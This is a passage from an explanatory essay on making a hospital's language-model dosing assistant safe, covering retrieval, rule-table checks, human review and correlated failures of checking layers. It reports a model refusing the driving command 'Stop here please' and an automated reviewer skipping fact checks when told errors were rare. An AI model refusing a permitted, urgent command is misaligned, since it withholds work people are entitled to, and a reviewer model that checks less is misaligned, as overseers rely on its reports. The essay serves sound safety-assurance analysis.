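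How far the input space shrinks depends on how staff enter their questions. If they type freely, they can still word each question in countless ways. If they choose the drug, age band, kidney function and liver function from menus, only the 120,000 combinations counted earlier remain, and the hospital could test them all. But an ordinary lookup program could then answer every question, so the hospital would hardly need a language model.

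Zhou treats advice outside the permitted scope as a separate risk category, even if the advice is correct, and wants testers to confirm that an assistant refuses or redirects questions outside that scope. A filter can miss some of these questions. For example, "How much ibuprofen for a child with chickenpox?" looks like a dose question, but the safe answer is to avoid the drug. Restricting scope also doesn't prevent wrong answers to permitted questions.

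### Answering from an approved source

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches an approved collection for passages relevant to the question, then gives the model both the question and the passages. If the assistant must also quote the passage it used, a nurse can compare the dose in the answer with the quotation, which makes a wrong answer easier to recognize.

Retrieval can also make answers worse. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts judged 800 answers from GPT-4o and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, half of them written with retrieval. The retrieval system fetched 16 passages per question from guidelines, textbooks, research papers and Wikipedia. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and together the passages supported only a third of the statements a good answer needed. The models often used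 irrelevant passages, and factual accuracy fell by up to 6% compared with answers without retrieval. Filtering out irrelevant passages and rewording the search queries raised scores on two difficult sets of exam questions, by 12% and 8.2% for Llama and by 3.4% and 6.6% for GPT-4o.

Both models are old, and the hospital's search is easier because it has 2,000 drugs to choose from and can look them up by name. But models add and omit things even when they have the right source. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from model-written clinical notes. They found invented content at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at 3.45%. They judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect a patient's care, or about one in every 155 sentences checked.

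A program can confirm that a quotation appears word for word in the formulary, but it can't easily confirm that the quotation answers the question. The assistant might quote the adult dose for a child, or stop just before the sentence that halves the dose for patients with kidney failure. As *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out, a summary containing only statements from its source can still reverse the source's meaning by leaving something out. An accurate quotation will also repeat any error in the formulary.

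### Checking each dose against a rule table

Before the assistant displays a dose, an ordinary program can compare it with a table of the lowest and highest acceptable doses for each drug, age and weight. If the dose is outside the range, the program blocks the answer and shows the formulary entry instead. Pharmacists can proofread the table, and engineers can test the program at its boundary values.

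The table gives the hospital a precise failure criterion for doses, and the program can detect a wrong dose however fluently the model states it. The size of the input space also matters less, because the program checks every answer in use, even to questions no tester thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby favour such checks because it doesn't matter how a model produced an answer if the answer passes a sound, independent check.

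The program also needs correct information about the patient. Suppose the assistant reads 44 lb as 44 kg, as in the invented registry entry, and answers 660 mg. If the program takes the weight from the model's reading of the question, it also calculates 660 mg and allows the dose. If it takes the weight from the patient's record, it finds 20 kg and blocks the answer. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same weakness in self-driving cars, where a guard can't protect a pedestrian the main system has failed to detect if both use the same model of the road.

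Some errors would pass even with the right weight. The program would miss a dose that is within the usual range but too high for a patient with failing kidneys, unless the table covers kidney function and the program has a recent blood test. A table of doses for single drugs can't be used to detect a missing warning about combining methotrexate and trimethoprim. The program might also fail to find the dose in a phrase such as "one and a half tablets", so the hospital should require a fixed format.

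Narrower ranges catch more errors but block more correct answers. If the program wrongly blocked 2% of answers, staff would get about 200 false alarms a day and might stop taking them seriously.

### Human review

A pharmacist reviewing an answer can recognize a well-written error and use judgement where the failure criterion has gaps. But reviewing all 10,000 daily answers at two minutes each would take 333 hours, the work of about 42 pharmacists on eight-hour shifts. The hospital would have to reserve review for answers about high-risk drugs and answers that a program flagged or that had a low confidence score.

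Several medical studies suggest that review removes many errors:

- *For the record*, a review of AI-assisted note-taking, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.
- In a randomized trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of a medical model's responses. When cardiologists supervised the model, they usually identified its hallucinations, and the combination led to fewer errors overall.
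- *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes one draft, out of 50, that recorded a splint nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the false entry, and the least experienced left it in.
- *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* cites a study by Ong and colleagues in which a model and a physician together detected more medication errors than either did alone.

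Other experiments show how easily a machine's suggestion can mislead an expert. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

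Reviewers notice large errors more easily than small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately changed. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors overall, with rates of 29% for the smallest and 55% for the largest, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. A pharmacist may therefore be more likely to notice 3,000 mg than 330 mg when the right dose is 300 mg.

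Reviewers may do better with a warning about the particular answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, based on the judgments of three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9).

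A reassuring accuracy figure can lead a reviewer to check less and let more errors through. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an automated reviewer checked drafts, 30% of which contained errors. When told the true rate, it looked up facts in every review, and no wrong figure got through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished documents contained a wrong figure.

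The hospital's pharmacists would know that errors were rare. At one error in 1,000 answers, a pharmacist who reviewed 240 unselected answers a day would come across an error about every four days. In the mammogram and ChatGPT experiments, 30% to 50% of the suggestions were wrong. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so these experiments may overstate how well reviewers would do in a hospital. The hospital could measure how often its pharmacists catch errors by occasionally planting some in the answers they review.

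### When several layers fail together

Suppose the model gives a dangerous dose in 1 in 1,000 answers and a check misses 1 in 100 errors. Multiplying the two rates gives

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

which is exactly the hospital's limit. But this is valid only if the check is no more likely to miss the errors the model actually makes than errors in general. In practice, the questions that mislead the model may also mislead the check.

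Imagine that 1% of questions are hard, perhaps because they concern patients with several illnesses. The model gets 5% of these wrong, and the check misses half of the errors. On routine questions, both do much better. For 100,000 questions, the results are:

| | Routine | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Dangerous doses from the model | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Share the check misses | 0.5% | 50% | 25% |
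| Dangerous doses that reach staff | 0.25 | 25 | about 25 |

The model's overall error rate is still 1 in 1,000. A trial that planted errors in randomly chosen questions would also find that the check misses about 1% of the errors, since only 1% of them would be in hard questions. Yet the system lets through 2.5 dangerous doses a day, 25 times the hospital's limit of one every ten days.

In general, if e is the chance that the model errs on a given question and m is the chance that the check would miss the error, the rate of dangerous doses that reach staff is

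average(e × m) = average(e) × average(m) + Cov(e, m)

The covariance, Cov(e, m), is positive when both chances tend to be high on the same questions. In this example, multiplying the average chances gives one dangerous dose per 100,000 answers, and the covariance adds about 24 more.

In practice, separate layers of checking can miss the same error. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a court filing whose invented cases got past both the lawyer who filed it and the trial court, which relied on them in its order. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71 and all of them together found 93, so the systems caught some of one another's misses. But the seven errors that none of them found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A missing drug warning could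 similarly pass several of the hospital's checks, because each check examines what the answer contains.

The hospital could try to measure how often the check misses the model's own errors. To show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of them, the check would have to catch 299 in a row. If the model makes one error per 1,000 answers, pharmacists would have to mark about 299,000 answers to find that many errors, which is almost exactly the number needed to test the limit directly. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore see no feasible way to validate that two layers fail independently, although they think testers can gain modest confidence that they do.

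Adding a layer therefore saves little testing unless the hospital has other reasons to trust that layer, such as an examination of its design. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, an unexamined system that has run for n hours without a failure has an even chance of running another n hours without one. If an assessor has examined the system's design and is 95% confident that it has no faults, it is likely to run another 10n hours without a failure. The hospital can examine a rule table and a short program in this way, but not a language model.

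Nuclear plants combine strong and weak layers. An operational system runs the plant, and a limitation system intervenes to keep conditions within safe bounds. If both fail, a shutdown system takes over. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, and the other two reduce how often it has to act. Similarly, the hospital could rely on the rule table to stop overdoses and use retrieval and human review to reduce the number of wrong doses that reach the table.

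### How safety engineers judge language models as components

Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can currently assure a language model itself, because its developers don't understand its workings well enough to justify a strong claim about its behaviour. They also don't rely on guardrails built into the model, since these depend on the same internal representations as the answers. They expect minor failures to become rarer as models improve, but see little reason to think serious ones will decline significantly.

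They illustrate this with two imaginary systems. One has 100 serious faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million uses. The other has 100,000 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen nearly all the faults in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. Fixing every fault they see would therefore greatly improve the first system but barely change the second.

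Part of their argument is dated. In their report, last revised in June 2025, they expect frequent failures because language models have no explicit model of the world, but models have since become much more accurate on factual questions. Still, a lower average error rate doesn't show which of the two imaginary systems a model resembles.

Bloomfield and Rushby think statistically valid testing might provide enough assurance where failures pose no immediate threat to life. They roughly equate "weak" assurance with one failure in 1,000 and "modest" assurance with one in a million, so the hospital's limit lies between the two. For more dangerous uses, they want guards outside the model.

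In *What's Your Context*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) warn that the development of general-purpose AI can be too complex for established assurance methods, which were designed for specific contexts. They still aim to help companies that use closed models in safety-critical products by setting out what to consider upstream and downstream.

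An experiment from June 2026 shows how such an argument can fail. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) drafted a safety argument for a car that obeys spoken commands. They used Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a speech recognizer transcribes the driver's words and a language model chooses a script to control the car. To address the hazard of delayed steering, the argument had to show that the model would do what the driver intended and respond in time.

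The researchers gave four models 30 commands each, covering highways, intersections and parking, and compared the chosen scripts with those picked by simple keyword rules:

| Model | Agreement with keyword rules | Longest response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.0% | 4.5 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 63.3% | 105.1 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 5.2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7% | 4.6 seconds |

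At 108 km/h, a car travels about 135 metres in 4.5 seconds and more than three kilometres in 105 seconds. The most striking failure came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest model, which replied "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request" when the driver said "Stop here please". The other three models chose the script for stopping.

Agreement with the keyword rules is a poor measure of safety. For "Please speed up", the rules and all four models chose a lane change to the left. The researchers also spoke the commands again for each model, so differences in transcription affected the results. In Claude's run, the speech recognizer returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", but the system still chose a lane change to the left. Thirty commands are too few to estimate failure rates, and the researchers present the results only as evidence that such failures can happen.

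They conclude that their safety argument is incomplete and that models that reason at length are unsuitable for controlling a car. The report of the cardiology trial similarly describes letting language models work autonomously in medicine as premature.

The hospital has an advantage over the car because its system can fail safely. If the assistant refuses a question or answers slowly, a nurse can open the formulary, whereas a driver who needs to stop can't wait for a late answer. The hospital can therefore block doubtful answers freely, as long as staff can always reach the formulary or a pharmacist. Adelard similarly sees room for AI in nuclear operations where the wider system can accept or accommodate its unreliability.

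The assistant's safety case would be easiest to make if the model never wrote doses. The model would turn a nurse's typed question into a drug, a weight, an age and a level of kidney function. The nurse would confirm these details, and a short, ordinary program would look up the dose in the formulary. The safety case would depend mainly on the formulary, the program and the nurse's confirmation. The model could still misread 44 lb as 44 kg, and a tired nurse might confirm it, so the program should also compare the weight with the patient's record. This assistant would be less useful than one that answers freely. For a patient with several illnesses and six other drugs, it would have to send the nurse to a pharmacist.
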